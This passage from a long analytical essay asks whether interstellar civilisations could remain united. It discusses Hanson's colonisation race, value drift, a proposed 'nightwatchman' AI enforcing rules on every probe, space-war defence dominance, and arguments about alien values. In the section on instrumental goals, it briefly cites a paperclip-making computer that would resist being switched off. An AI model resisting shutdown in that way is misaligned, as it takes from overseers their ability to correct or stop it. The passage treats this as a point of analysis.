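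*N*/*A* falls to exactly 1 at the edge. If colonies there each founded two successors, some could launch earlier or aim farther, lose more seeds on the way and still increase in number. They would pull ahead and become the new leading edge. This continues until colonies have no spare growth left to trade for speed. At that point, a colony that launches a million seeds can expect one to survive.

The founders' wishes make little difference to this result. Suppose 999 founders in 1,000 want their descendants to settle down and build, while one wants to travel. If that founder's descendants advance 1 per cent faster, they will be 100 light years ahead by the time the others have gone 10,000, and will reach every new star first. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson describes life at the edge as hard and without luxuries, because colonists who use resources for anything except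 growth and travel fall behind.

The model offers an alternative to Hart's conclusion that we are alone. Colonists who fell behind would hurry to catch up and would ignore any resource that took too long to exploit. They might leave behind a few untouched systems like ours, large amounts of unused starlight and gas, and some rubbish and wrecked seeds. Hanson compares this to the aftermath of a wildfire that has burned the kindling but left the tree trunks. Astronomers should be able to find the wall of activity where the colonists are now, though it may be very far away.

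But Hanson's later work casts doubt on this prediction. If even a few colonists stayed behind when the rest moved on, those few could develop their own oasis and then resettle the empty ones around it. The region would soon be "lively and full". Hanson thinks some colonists probably would stay behind, and he expects them to be able to hold their territory because he assumes that defending a developed oasis takes far fewer resources than conquering it. He therefore needs another assumption to explain why the sky looks untouched, perhaps that powerful weapons make everyone hide.

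The model also assumes fragmentation from the start, since its colonists are free to act on different values. In 2008, Hanson explained how they might get that freedom. While the home system is still growing or innovating quickly, it can send richer and better-equipped forces after anyone who leaves without permission. Once growth and innovation slow, it loses that advantage. In a message to Wei Dai, who had commented on the 1998 paper, Hanson wrote that the effort needed to catch colonists who slip ahead of the wave rises roughly exponentially with their lead. A strong, stable government that kept control through this period could prevent the race. Hanson gave at least a 5 per cent chance that his assumptions would apply well to at least 5 per cent of our descendants a million years from now.

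Selection would make the leading colonists very similar. They would choose the same kinds of oases, wait about as long before launching seeds, and send them at about the same speed. An observer who saw a thousand colonies behaving alike might infer that they had a common government, though they were competing for the same stars. Their conduct would also be poor evidence of what their ancestors or the rest of their species valued, because only the fastest would have reached the frontier.

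### Values that can be copied exactly

These arguments depend on values varying or changing as settlers spread. Human values change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. Assadi points out that advanced AI systems need not age, that others could copy them like other software, and that digital error correction might preserve even very complex values indefinitely. If a system's goals did drift, it might be possible to restore an earlier version.

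Even simple redundancy can correct errors very reliably. Suppose a colony keeps three copies of its founding values, and each digit in each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of being corrupted between checks. If the errors are independent and the colony always goes with the majority, the chance of getting a particular digit wrong is about three in a trillion. Colonies could preserve their values this way without exchanging messages, so separation would not have to cause drift. This would also change Hart's arithmetic, because a thousand colonies running the same mind in similar circumstances would be much closer to making one choice than a thousand independent ones.

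Minds like these might also do well in Hanson's race without giving up their other aims. They could spread as fast as anyone else until no unclaimed stars were left, and then pursue what their founders wanted. The extra instructions would weigh almost nothing. If they slowed a probe by one part in a trillion, it would fall only a hundredth of a light year behind over ten billion light years. Selection for speed would therefore barely favour a probe whose only aim was to spread.

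But identical values don't guarantee cooperation. If every copy wants as many stars as possible for itself, the copies will be rivals. To cooperate, they need a goal that doesn't depend on who holds it, such as filling the galaxy with happy people, whoever creates them. Even then, colonies with different information might disagree about how to achieve the goal, and discussing it would take years or millennia.

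Copying minds could also speed up change. Assadi notes that if competition were uncontrolled, digital minds that are easy to copy and modify might evolve rapidly, and their goals could change as they did. Exact copying therefore supports unity only if something stops the colonists from altering the copies, such as local enforcement by machines of the kind that Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) considers. Copying alone also could not unite species that began with different values.

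### Whether star travel requires a free society

The problems of distance begin only when a society leaves home. The economist Pierre Lemieux, writing on Econlib, argues that neither an authoritarian government nor a "social organism" with individuals for cells could develop and sustain the technology for interstellar travel. In his view, science needs free speech, open discussion and constant criticism, while technology needs competition, entrepreneurs and efficient markets. He draws on Friedrich Hayek's idea that the knowledge an economy needs is dispersed among its members, so no central planner can make good use of it. Lemieux concludes that any alien visitors would be used to liberty or, at worst, would be outlaws from a free society.

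Readers raised several objections to the article. One reader pointed to social insects, whose colonies are both more restrictive and more harmonious than any human dictatorship. Another argued that central planning fails because of the way large numbers of humans exchange information, and that other species or machines might not have this problem. Some computer networks work better with central processing. Lemieux replied that individuals don't like to be "building blocks", but this is an observation about humans. He had explicitly assumed that extraterrestrials are subject to the same social-scientific laws as we are, and the objections are mainly to that assumption.

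The human evidence is mixed too. The Soviet Union reached space before the United States. One of Lemieux's defenders answered that totalitarian states can achieve impressive things for a while by redirecting existing resources, but they create few new resources and eventually run out. This might rule out a long programme of interstellar exploration. It would be less of an obstacle to a single expedition, which might be enough if the settlers could support themselves and launch their own ships.

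Lemieux may be right about planning, but a society can have one government without a planned economy. A democratic world republic, one of Bostrom's examples of a singleton, could leave research and trade to its citizens and still stop rival powers from forming. So Lemieux gives a reason to expect that many people will make decisions independently within an advanced society, but little reason to expect several sovereign powers.

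The argument is also strongest while a society still has much to discover. Another reader suggested that a liberal society could become illiberal, keep its existing technology, and live off it for a very long time, as Hanson's restrictive world government might.

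## Whether unity could survive expansion into space

A civilisation that wanted to stay united might keep everyone at home, by preference or by force, or it might send settlers out with some means of enforcing common rules. Any such plan would have to work for a very long time, even on the members least willing to follow it.

### Staying compact

Ćirković contrasts his compact "city-state", which might fetch materials from nearby stars but would not settle them, with an "empire-state" that spreads from star to star, using more and more resources. He admits that both models are oversimplified and that real civilisations would probably mix them, but thinks the city-state is the better guide.

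His main argument is that beyond a certain size, a computer works less well as it grows, and he expects advanced civilisations to care a great deal about computation. Signals take longer to pass between the parts of a computer spread over a larger volume, and limited bandwidth and noise add to the losses. Digital worlds also offer more freedom than physical ones, because their inhabitants can reshape them at will. A civilisation that preferred them could still study the rest of the galaxy with telescopes and tiny probes.

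A civilisation that stayed compact would not soon run out of energy. Fusion in stars converts less than 1 per cent of their mass into usable energy. Ćirković points out that the gravitational field of a stellar remnant, such as a neutron star or a black hole, holds at least ten times as much. He also sees a political advantage in staying compact, because an empire needs large military and colonial forces, which a tyrant could turn against its citizens.

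These are good reasons to think that a civilisation wouldn't need to expand, but some of its members might still gain by expanding. Using one star ten times better is a small gain compared with using the 100 billion or more stars in the galaxy, and distant stars can be worth having even if they can't work together as one computer. Someone who wanted as many minds as possible to exist could accept the delays. Ćirković raises an objection like Hart's against other answers to the Fermi question, but it also applies to his own. Even within a single civilisation, one dissenting group with a ship could start an empire.

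As a possible remedy, he mentions Parkinson's idea that efficient city-states might contain any neighbour that tried to build an empire. But the city-states would have to keep watch and use force across interstellar distances, taking on some of the burdens they had stayed at home to avoid.

### Banning settlement

A government that didn't trust its citizens to stay could forbid them to leave. *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict* by Hanson explains why a world government would be tempted to do this. By the time people can settle other stars, he expects such a government to be managing economic competition, population growth and changes in values. Independent colonies could undo all of this and would lower the status of the central rulers. Hanson doubts that Earth could keep control of the colonies, and giving them an equal say would slow decisions for everyone else.

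The government would also have to keep control of every colony. If just one group escaped for good and became "grabby", Hanson's word for civilisations that expand aggressively, its descendants could fill the space everyone else had agreed to leave empty. He expects this risk to grow as colonies multiply and spread farther apart, and as technology improves. The government might therefore ban colonies beyond a manageable distance.

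A ban can fail in the same way, though the government would have fewer places to watch. For the ban to have a 99 per cent chance of lasting a million years, the chance of a successful escape would have to stay below about one in a million per century. One reader objected that people escape even from North Korea. Leaving for another star should be much harder than crossing a border, since the fugitives would have to build and launch a ship without the government stopping them. How much harder depends on how small a ship could found a colony. If a few grams of self-copying machinery were enough, the government might have to watch every workshop in the planetary system.

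The ban would also leave a civilisation at a great disadvantage if it later met a grabby one. Hanson estimates that humanity, if it lasts, will do so in roughly a billion years. He suspects that the rulers of a civilisation that stayed at home would give such a distant danger little weight, or deny that grabby aliens exist.

### Sending the rules along

The research organisation Forethought proposes letting people leave but keeping them governed. It argues that punishment after the event cannot work between galaxies, because the neighbours of a conquered galaxy might not hear of the conquest for millions of years, and each would prefer to leave the response to somebody else. Enforcement therefore has to be local and already in place. Every probe would carry a "nightwatchman", a superintelligent AI named after the philosopher Robert Nozick's minimal state, which protects people and their property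 and does little else.

The nightwatchman would remain more powerful than anyone in its colony. To do so, it might have to monitor every large industrial site and ensure that any new superintelligence was either loyal to it or unable to interfere. It would require every probe to carry a copy of itself, so enforcement would spread as fast as settlement. It would stop colonists from seizing what belonged to others, wasting resources in a race for new stars, or creating suffering on an astronomical scale. It could also enforce contracts between distant colonies and perhaps collect taxes. The colonists would govern themselves in other matters.

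It would also have to stop anyone from destroying the universe. One speculative danger is vacuum decay, in which space would fall into a lower energy state, starting a bubble that would grow at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25 per cent chance that a civilisation with mature technology could trigger this deliberately.

Slow or simple probes could safely leave without a nightwatchman. But the first probe able to win a race to settle other stars would have to carry one, because a colony with a head start might outrun or overpower anything sent after it. The nightwatchmen would also have to be extraordinarily reliable, as Forethought hopes to keep the expected number of failures, across all colonies and the whole future, far below one. If people settled 100 billion planetary systems and accepted an expected 0.01 failures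 in total, the risk of failure in each planetary system over its entire history could be no more than one in ten trillion.

Backups and error correction can protect a nightwatchman against random damage, but not against a design flaw, which all identical copies would share. Using several designs would make it less likely that every colony has a flaw, but more likely that at least one does. Suppose each design has a 1 per cent chance of a fatal flaw. If every colony uses the same design, there is a 1 per cent chance that all of them are at risk. If the colonies are divided equally among ten independent designs, the chance that at least one design is flawed rises to nearly 10 per cent, but a single flawed design puts only a tenth of the colonies at risk. Variety is therefore safer if a failure harms only the colony where it happens, but more dangerous if one failed colony could destroy all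 the others.

Even a perfectly reliable nightwatchman might enforce a bad code for ever. Forethought acknowledges that too broad a code could end moral progress, while people would find ways around one that was too narrow. Legitimate authorities could send out amendments, for instance after a vote. But a vote of the whole galaxy would take at least 100,000 years, and settlements beyond the cosmic horizon would receive no amendments. Their code would be permanent unless the nightwatchmen could revise it themselves or had instructions to switch themselves off. Forethought's writers would probably oppose their own plan if nobody could guarantee that the nightwatchmen would enforce only a narrow code.

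A civilisation governed this way would come close to being a singleton, since the nightwatchmen could defeat any challenge and decide who owned which stars. It might not be an agent by List's stricter test, because prohibitions don't give the colonies a common aim. An observer who saw that no colony tortured anyone would learn something about the people who wrote the code but very little about the colonists.

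### Spreading quietly

A civilisation might also limit drift by settling thinly, placing only a small outpost in each planetary system and leaving the stars visibly unchanged. There would be fewer people to develop new values, and no outpost would begin with the means to rebel. A faction that broke away would be vastly outnumbered. The outposts might also share a reason to stay quiet, such as fear of attracting a stronger civilisation, and could act on it without waiting for orders.

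But keeping outposts small weakens the enforcers as well as the rebels. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, roughly one part in 20 trillion of the Sun's output. If an outpost using that much power began doubling its use every year, it would be using the whole output of a star like the Sun after about 44 years. Neighbours 4.2 light years away would not see the first signs for 4.2 years, and their ships, travelling at a tenth of the speed of light, would need another 42 years to get there, so they would arrive about two years after the outpost had reached that level.

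Faster ships, slower growth or a guard inside each outpost would help the enforcers. Adding guards would make the plan a version of the nightwatchman proposal, but without them it relies on the outposts continuing to want the same thing, which distance makes doubtful.

### Whether galaxies would fight

If every such plan failed, the civilisation would split, but its parts would not necessarily fight. Much depends on whether space is defence-dominant, meaning that holding territory takes far fewer resources than capturing it. The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025), in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, imagines a war under the known laws of physics between the Milky Way and the Andromeda galaxy, about 2.5 million light years away. Each galaxy has a mature civilisation that can use the energy of all its stars, and the two civilisations are about equally strong.

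The attacker could use lasers, whose light would arrive without warning. Millidge supposes that a galaxy could focus 10³⁵ watts on a spot a few hundred kilometres across. Tearing the Earth apart takes about 10³² joules, so the beam would do it in a thousandth of a second. Millidge gives ten microseconds, which doesn't fit his own numbers. The attacker sees the target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive, so the attacker must predict five million years of motion. Stars and planets move predictably enough to hit, but a habitat that changed its speed by one metre per second at the start of that period would end up about 1,000 times the Earth–Sun distance from where the attacker expected it.

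Projectiles travelling at nearly the speed of light could steer towards a moving target, but the defender would have time to react. At 90 per cent of the speed of light, a projectile would arrive about 280,000 years after the light from its launch. The defender could make it miss without destroying it, by using a laser to blind its sensors and push it slightly off course. Space is so empty that the projectile would then almost certainly hit nothing else. Attackers could keep their projectiles cold and dark and send them in swarms, while defenders could place sensors far outside their galaxy and spread dust along the likely approaches. Millidge expects defenders to do better, though he doesn't think this is guaranteed.

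An invasion fleet would be easier to stop. It has to slow down at its destination, which may mean carrying fuel for braking and pointing a bright exhaust at the enemy for thousands of years. The invaders would then face an established industry while their own supplies were millions of light years away.

Millidge concludes that the attacker would probably use more resources than it could gain. Even an AI that wanted only to make paperclips would end up with more of them if it stayed in its own galaxy. He makes exceptions for attackers who hate their neighbours and for young civilisations that have not prepared their defences. Rob Wiblin, who presented the analysis for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, adds that an attacker who wanted to stop something its neighbours were doing might need fewer resources to do so by negotiating. If Millidge is right, a long peace between galaxies would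 be poor evidence of goodwill, because greedy and generous civilisations would leave each other alone for the same reason.

However, to defend itself, a civilisation has to scatter its people and industry among billions of habitats on irregular orbits. This slows communication and rules out the dense settlements that would allow the fastest thinking. Millidge assumes, in a footnote, that the civilisation is fairly unified and that error correction keeps its parts from diverging, so he doesn't show that a civilisation could stay united while living like this. If an enemy can't track the habitats, their own government might also have difficulty tracking them.

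### Objections to the physics

An anonymous critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, challenges several of Millidge's figures, especially for the lasers. All beams spread as they travel. The radius of the spot is

*r* = 1.22 × *λ* × *L* / *D*

where *λ* is the wavelength, *L* is the distance and *D* is the width of the emitter. Millidge writes of emitters thousands of kilometres across. With infrared light of one micrometre, a 1,000-kilometre emitter would make a spot in Andromeda with a radius of about 29 million kilometres. To reduce the radius to 300 kilometres, the emitter would have to be nearly 100 million kilometres wide, about two-thirds of the distance from the Earth to the Sun. (The critique gives a width at least 1,000 times greater, which doesn't follow from its own formula.)

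The objection is correct, but it doesn't rule out the weapon. Millidge's civilisations build telescope arrays more than 100 times wider than that, although a laser emitter with large gaps would send most of its power outside the spot. If an attacker could supply 10³⁵ watts, even the wider beam would deliver enough energy to break up the Earth within a day. Weaker lasers would in any case help the defender, and the critique also concludes that defence probably wins between galaxies.

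The critique also objects that deflecting a projectile takes a lot of energy. Changing the speed of a billion-kilogram projectile by 25 metres per second would take about 10²⁰ joules, or around two months of humanity's current energy use. But accelerating the same projectile to 90 per cent of the speed of light takes about a million times as much, so the defender keeps a large advantage. Millidge's suggestion of sheltering behind black holes is weaker, because a black hole's gravity can focus light onto the region behind it.

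Millidge's assumption that the two sides are equal matters more for a civilisation that has split up. Colonies founded thousands of years apart may have very different strengths, at least until they all reach the limits of technology. A defender's advantage of ten to one is little help against an attacker with 1,000 times the resources.

### Wars between neighbours

A civilisation that spreads from star to star will probably divide long before it reaches another galaxy, and Millidge finds that defence has only a small advantage between neighbouring stars. An attacker at the nearest star would be aiming with information about eight years out of date by the time the beam arrived. Over that time, a change in speed of one metre per second shifts a habitat's position by about 265,000 kilometres, less than the distance from the Earth to the Moon. The attacker would have to search an area about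 350 billion times smaller than if it were firing from Andromeda.

Millidge therefore expects that rival settlers who reach a galaxy at about the same time may fight short, early wars until one side wins. After that, each galaxy would be very hard to take from its owner. On this account, conquest might unify whole galaxies while leaving the universe divided. But the victors would still have to govern a whole galaxy, and the delays that make conquest difficult would also help later rebels.

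At much shorter distances, attack may have the advantage. *In Defense of Space Offense* (Kleitz, 2025) argues that it does in space conflicts between today's states. Defenders on land can hide, fortify their positions and stay close to their supplies, while attackers tend to lose momentum as they advance. Kleitz argues that the transparency and remoteness of space remove these benefits for defenders and make attacking easier. The best defence would then be an immediate counterattack, which Kleitz calls a "parallel offensive". Deterrence and arms control might still prevent war.

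Inkstick's *With Starlink, Ukraine Is Making Space a Defensive Domain* reaches the opposite conclusion, because states can now rely on constellations of thousands of satellites instead of a few valuable ones. This fits Millidge's advice to spread out. Kleitz's argument applies best where targets are close, visible and few, as the first settlements on other planets would be.

### Federation in the Solar System

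Wendt built on Deudney's theory of weapons and the size of states. In *Dark Skies* (2020), Deudney warns of war between such settlements. *Brightening the Skies* (Crawford, 2022) summarises the argument and replies to it. Deudney argues that people who can move asteroids to mine them could also aim them at a planet. A world government on Earth would become only "one of many world governments", and fear of the others might turn even a republic into a tyranny. Colonists might also evolve into beings with little in common with humans. Deudney concludes that humanity should not settle space, even if it becomes able to.

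Crawford agrees that an anarchic expansion would be dangerous, but thinks a federation could prevent it. Each colony would join the federation when the colony was founded and run its own affairs, while the federal government dealt with shared problems and protected individual rights. Crawford's model is the United States, which added 37 states to the original 13 and has had one civil war. The Solar System would not be too large for such a government. Deudney measures "effective distance" by the time a message takes. By that measure, Pluto is about five hours from the Earth, much closer than Georgia was to New Hampshire in 1787, when a letter might take weeks.

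The comparison shows that a government could communicate with the whole Solar System, but not that settlers would accept its authority. Crawford acknowledges the political scientist Hans Morgenthau's objection that Americans had a common identity before they had a common state. Crawford hopes that seeing the Earth from space will give humanity a similar identity, though the view might mean less to people born on Mars. The United States also fought many wars against the Native American nations whose land it took, so a federation that keeps peace among its members may still be dangerous to outsiders. A federal government also could not act in time to protect citizens in colonies around other stars.

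### The facts that would decide it

Within one planetary system, unity is physically possible, and whether it happens will depend on politics. Between stars, much depends on how small and cheap a successful colony ship can be. If launching one takes the open effort of a whole planet, a government can ban settlement or put a nightwatchman on every ship. If a small group can do it in secret, somebody will probably get away eventually.

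Unity also depends on whether engineers can build an AI that keeps the same goals for billions of years, despite repeated copying and clever colonists who want to change it. They would have to prove this in advance, since a failure light years away might be impossible to correct. Such an AI could enforce a common code without the civilisation having to send messages. Without one, even a civilisation that wants unity will probably lose it as it spreads.

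Conditions that favour peace between stars may also favour fragmentation. If defence is much easier than attack, nobody can force a breakaway colony to return, so the civilisation may be peaceful but permanently divided. If attack is easier, a strong centre might be able to recover lost colonies, and settlers would have more reason to accept a common authority before they left.

All this would change if one colony could destroy everyone else, for example by triggering vacuum decay. A large civilisation could then survive for long only if all its members chose not to do this or something stopped them, so any that had lasted would have to be united on at least that point. If no such catastrophe is possible, a galaxy could contain many reckless colonies and still survive. Particle physicists may be able to find out which is true long before anyone can build a starship.

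## The case that human behaviour is a guide to other minds

Even if we knew how large a united civilisation could grow, we would not know what it wants. Anyone trying to work that out can reason only from minds on Earth, mostly human ones. The danger is projection, or attributing a human motive to another mind without independent evidence for it. A good argument from human behaviour therefore has to explain why other minds would share a human trait.

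Writers have offered four reasons why human behaviour might be a guide to other minds. Humans may be typical. Other species may have faced the evolutionary problems that shaped us. Some goals may be useful to almost anyone. And whatever values civilisations begin with, the civilisations that spread furthest may have values that favour spreading. Each reason might support claims about behaviour, about final values (what a civilisation wants for its own sake), or both. These claims are distinct because the same behaviour can serve very different ends. For example, one civilisation might dismantle its asteroids to house more people, and another to build monuments to its dead.

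### Humans as a typical case

The mediocrity principle is the assumption that our own case is typical unless there is reason to think otherwise. It has a good record in astronomy. The Earth turned out not to be the centre of the universe, and planets around other stars, which were speculative until the 1990s, are common. Arik Kershenbaum's *The Zoologist's Guide to the Galaxy* (2021) extends the principle to biology, arguing that the Earth is unlikely to be so exceptional that life obeys different rules everywhere else. Carl Sagan was less sure, and wrote that for all we know biology is "mundane and provincial".

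Suppose we could rank all civilisations by some trait, such as how readily they use force. If ours is effectively a random pick, there is a 90 per cent chance that it is in neither the most violent 5 per cent nor the most peaceful 5 per cent. The same reasoning applies to final values, such as how much a civilisation cares about strangers, and no other argument from humans bears on final values so directly. But even if we rank near the middle, other civilisations may be very different from us, just as a person of median wealth may share a city with paupers and billionaires. We can't tell from a single case how widely civilisations vary.

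The principle also gives different answers depending on what we assume we are typical of, since we could be a typical civilisation on an atypical planet. The aerospace engineer Kelvin Long treats the Solar System as a typical planetary system, which implies that there should be other civilisations. Long finds the idea that we are alone unsatisfactory because it would give the Earth a special position. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* instead treats us as a typical civilisation. If there were a much easier evolutionary path to intelligence than ours, most civilisations would have taken it, and we should expect to find it in our own past. Since the path we find is difficult, intelligence is probably very rare, and we may be alone in the observable universe.

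Long also reasons by reversing roles. If we detected a young technological species near another star, we would probably want to know how dangerous it was, and Long imagines us grading the threat as green, amber or red. A one-tonne probe travelling at a twentieth of the speed of light would carry about 1,100 times the energy of the first nuclear test. Long therefore expects other civilisations to watch our space programmes much as the Allies watched German nuclear research in the Second World War. This forecast depends mainly on the danger of the probe, because any civilisation on a planet, however unlike us in other ways, has reason to worry about an object that could destroy a city.

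### Problems that every species faces

Natural selection requires only that offspring resemble their parents, that individuals vary, and that this variation is linked to reproductive success. It doesn't depend on DNA or a particular kind of planet. A self-copying molecule can improve only if its copies sometimes contain errors, but with too many errors its lineage would soon break down. So anything with parts that seem designed for a purpose, as eyes and limbs do, must have arisen through natural selection or been made by something that did.

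Evolutionary theory also predicts something about how complex aliens are built. The great jumps in complexity on Earth, which biologists call major transitions, came when units that had reproduced independently joined together and could afterwards reproduce only as parts of a whole. Genes formed genomes, simple cells merged into complex ones, cells formed bodies, and some insects formed colonies. These transitions happen only when almost all conflict between the parts disappears, because otherwise cheats spread at the expense of cooperators.

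Relatedness is one way to remove the conflict. Natural selection favours helping a relative when

*r* × *b* > *c*

where *r* is the proportion of genes the two share through common descent, *b* is the benefit to the relative and *c* is the cost to the helper, both measured in offspring. The cells of a hand share all their genes with the body's sperm or eggs, so they lose nothing by leaving reproduction to them. A worker termite shares half her genes with a full sibling, the same proportion as with her own young. She therefore passes on more genes by helping her mother whenever this produces more siblings than she could have had offspring. If her mother had many mates, most of the siblings would be half-siblings, who share only a quarter of her genes, and the worker would have to raise twice as many. This is why a bottleneck matters, such as a body that starts from one cell or a colony that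 starts from one pair. Unrelated partners can also unite if neither can reproduce without the other, as happened with our cells and the mitochondria that supply their energy.

Complex aliens should therefore consist of parts within parts, with something at each level that aligns the parts' interests. The reasoning is strong because it hardly depends on the details of life on Earth. But it explains only why the cells of an alien's body don't fight one another, not how the alien treats its neighbours. It also gives little support to the idea that societies naturally merge into single agents, because unrelated people who trade with one another, and who can each have children without the rest, don't meet the conditions for merging.

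Kershenbaum starts from the same point and tries to draw conclusions about behaviour. In a 2021 Quanta Magazine interview, *Why Extraterrestrial Life May Not Seem Entirely Alien*, he points out that flight evolved separately in birds, bats, pterosaurs and insects. All of them use wings, because there are very few ways to move through a fluid. By contrast, we have four limbs only because a fish with four fins came ashore almost 400 million years ago.

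Kershenbaum thinks some social behaviour is more like the wings than the limbs. Individuals on any planet will cooperate if they both gain. When he slowed down a dolphin's whistle, it sounded like a wolf's howl, and he believes this is because both animals have to send messages over long distances through surroundings that distort sound. A species that builds a radio telescope must share many ideas, so it will need something like language. Its ancestors probably sang, danced and told stories too, since these activities help hold a group together. He is less sure about family feeling, because much cooperation on Earth depends on shared genes and nobody knows how aliens inherit their traits.

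He illustrates the limits of such forecasts with a chicken. A biologist can predict that it will look for seeds but not which seeds it will find. Similarly, we might predict that members of a social species will care about some of their companions, but not which ones or whether they will care about anyone else.

Kershenbaum's book is sometimes much more specific. In the Overcoming Bias post *A Zoologist’s Guide to Our Past*, Hanson quotes passages in which Kershenbaum expects intelligent aliens to have families and pets, to read and write books, and perhaps to have needed violence to cooperate on a large scale. Hanson accepts that species at our stage may have had a history much like ours. But he expects us to meet aliens in about a billion years, and believes design will replace natural selection as the source of most lasting traits within the next thousand years or so. The aliens we meet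 would then have spent many millions of years redesigning themselves.

The book does discuss artificial life, and Kershenbaum argues there that even superintelligent machines would compete with one another and could not escape the rules of game theory. Hanson agrees that competition would continue, but thinks this gives little reason to expect pets or childcare. Kershenbaum replied that they did not disagree much. He is a zoologist, had limited his expectations about life after biology to one chapter, and was also interested in life without technology.

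The argument from shared problems can therefore support some claims about final values, because natural selection makes animals want certain things for their own sake. A parent, for example, doesn't usually feed its young as a means to something else. But these claims are about the values a species has when it first develops technology. Its evolutionary origins could matter for billions of years if it then learns to copy values exactly, as digital minds might, but they may soon matter very little if it edits its values freely.

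### Conway Morris and convergence

The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris makes the boldest claims about how closely other minds would resemble ours. His evidence is convergence, the independent evolution of similar features. As Conway Morris (2022) explains in *The Paradoxes of Evolutionary Convergence*, the last common ancestor of humans and octopuses had at most a simple eye-spot, yet both lineages evolved camera-like eyes. Some jellyfish also evolved them, and some single-celled organisms have a version. In his 2011 lecture *Predicting extraterrestrials*, he says that evolution can reach only a tiny fraction of the solutions possible in theory, and that intelligent, tool-making species are inevitable.

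One objection is that evolutionary history may have depended on lucky accidents. All plants and animals consist of complex cells, which many biologists believe arose only once. Conway Morris replies that evolution constantly reuses old parts. Simpler cells already had the proteins needed for a complex cell's internal skeleton, and many of the steps towards a nervous system took place in single-celled organisms. The loss of one step would therefore not have permanently prevented complex cells or nervous systems from evolving.

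Mass extinctions also seem to make the course of evolution depend on accident. Conway Morris thinks mammals would have become dominant even if the asteroid had missed the Earth 66 million years ago. They were already diversifying, and as the planet cooled, reptiles would have lost their dominance in the temperate regions. In his view, the extinction only brought the outcome forward by about 50 million years.

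He therefore warns that we should prepare for the worst. In a 2011 paper quoted in Live Science's *Study: If We're Not Alone, We Should Fear the Aliens*, he wrote that intelligent aliens would be just like us, and that "our far-from-glorious history" should make us cautious.

Eyes converge because optics allows few good designs. To support the warning, we would need a similar reason to think that there are few workable ways to treat strangers. Humans have conquered strangers, traded with them, taken them in and avoided them, and many of the societies that did these things lasted for centuries. A species with minds exactly like ours might do any of them, so convergence on a human mind would make the whole human range likely, not just the end that Conway Morris has picked.

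Similar behaviour can also come from very different minds. In *The non-prevalence of humanoids?* (2009), Conway Morris points to ants, whose agriculture and warfare strikingly resemble ours although their societies seem almost alien. Ants at war presumably have no thought of revenge or glory. So even if we learned that aliens fought wars, we would not know what they were fighting for.

Conway Morris's later work complicates this case. He argues that a deep gulf separates human thought from that of apes and crows, and that much of the apparent evidence for human-like thinking in animals comes from individuals raised by people. If language, art and storytelling, the very traits that would make an alien mind familiar, appeared in only one narrow branch of the primates, they are not examples of convergence. He calls the gulf a paradox and suggests that the usual accounts of how it arose miss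 the point.

He also doubts that there are any aliens to prepare for. Many planetary systems are billions of years older than ours, so he argues that if human-like species were common, some would have reached the Earth by the Cambrian period, more than 485 million years ago, and eaten our ancestors. He therefore believes that we are alone in the galaxy, even though he thinks the evolution of something like a human is inevitable. Other biologists dispute how common convergence is, and *Alternative Pathways in Astrobiology* suggests that only data on extraterrestrial life could settle the matter.

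### Goals that serve almost any aim

An instrumental goal is something an agent wants because it helps with almost any further aim. A computer that cared only about making paperclips would still have reason to gather materials and to stop people from switching it off, since it would make fewer paperclips if they did. In *The extraterrestrial hypothesis* (2025), William Lane uses this idea to predict the behaviour of other civilisations without assuming that they resemble us. Lane criticises the founders of the search for extraterrestrial intelligence for attributing their own values to strangers when they expected other civilisations to build welcoming radio beacons. Intelligence analysts call this error the "mirror image fallacy".

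Lane holds that we can know nothing of a civilisation's ultimate goals, but that whatever they are, it will want to preserve itself and acquire resources. *Self-Preservation and Information* works out what this would mean for a very advanced civilisation. Energy and raw materials would be easier to get at home than around another star, so the resource worth seeking elsewhere would be information, which is easy to transmit. Inhabited planets would be rich sources of information but also the greatest danger, because a young species might develop powerful weapons in a few centuries or reveal the older civilisation's position to a stronger one.

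Lane concludes that such a civilisation would hide, study inhabited planets and destroy potential rivals before they became dangerous. If its members lived for a very long time, they might regard a threat a million years away much as we regard one a century away. They would also struggle to build trust with rivals. On Earth, rivals often learn to cooperate by responding in kind to good and bad behaviour, but this requires repeated contact, which would give away the civilisation's location. It also fails when each side misreads what the other is doing. *Out There No One Has a Right to Die* calls a similar situation a Hobbesian trap, in which two sides that can't reassure each other both have reason to strike first.

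The general goals are better supported than the conclusion about destroying rivals. Suppose a young species, if left alone, has a probability *p* of destroying the older civilisation. Let *q* be the probability that attacking the young species proves fatal to the older civilisation, either because the attack fails and provokes revenge or because a stronger power sees it. If the attack would otherwise remove the threat, self-preservation favours attacking only when *p* is greater than *q*. The wish to survive doesn't determine either probability. *p* may be small if defenders have a large advantage in space, and *q* may be large if being noticed is as dangerous as Lane believes.

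Lane allows human behaviour only as a check on whether the predictions are plausible. One example is Dick Cheney's remark in 2001 that the United States had to treat a 1 per cent chance of al-Qaeda getting a nuclear weapon as a certainty. This shows that some human leaders think the way Lane describes, but others have lived for decades beside hostile nuclear powers without attacking them.

The argument also assumes that a civilisation acts as one agent towards outsiders. Lane defends this assumption on practical grounds, because without it there would be too many possibilities to build a theory on. But a civilisation spread across many stars would probably not be a single agent. Each faction would have its own survival to think about, and one might broadcast its position while the rest were hiding.

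Lane does avoid the monocultural fallacy on one point, because the argument doesn't need every civilisation to believe in striking first. If just one does and has enough reach, the others must hide or risk destruction, whatever they would have preferred. We could then learn something from their silence about the danger they faced, but nothing about their values.

The argument is designed to support claims only about behaviour, and only where a civilisation's final values don't rule that behaviour out. Lane sets those values aside because they seem unlikely to affect us unless they explicitly concern less advanced civilisations. But some values do concern them, such as wanting all thinking beings to flourish. A civilisation with that value would also want to survive, but it might accept some risk to itself rather than destroy a younger species.

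### Values that favour spreading

The civilisations that end up with most of the stars may have a very different mix of values from civilisations as a whole. Suppose 99 civilisations in 100 stay in their own planetary systems while the hundredth settles a billion systems. Only about one in ten million inhabited systems would belong to a civilisation that stayed at home. Anyone who met aliens at a random inhabited star would almost certainly meet some who wanted to spread, or whose founders did.

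Hanson's race among colonists is an example of this selection within one civilisation. It can also operate between civilisations that have never met, but there it favours some values over others much less strongly. Like the digital minds in Hanson's race, civilisations with very different aims could all spread first and pursue those aims afterwards. Even if one spread at 99 per cent of the speed of light and another at 98 per cent, the faster would fill only about 3 per cent more space in the same time.

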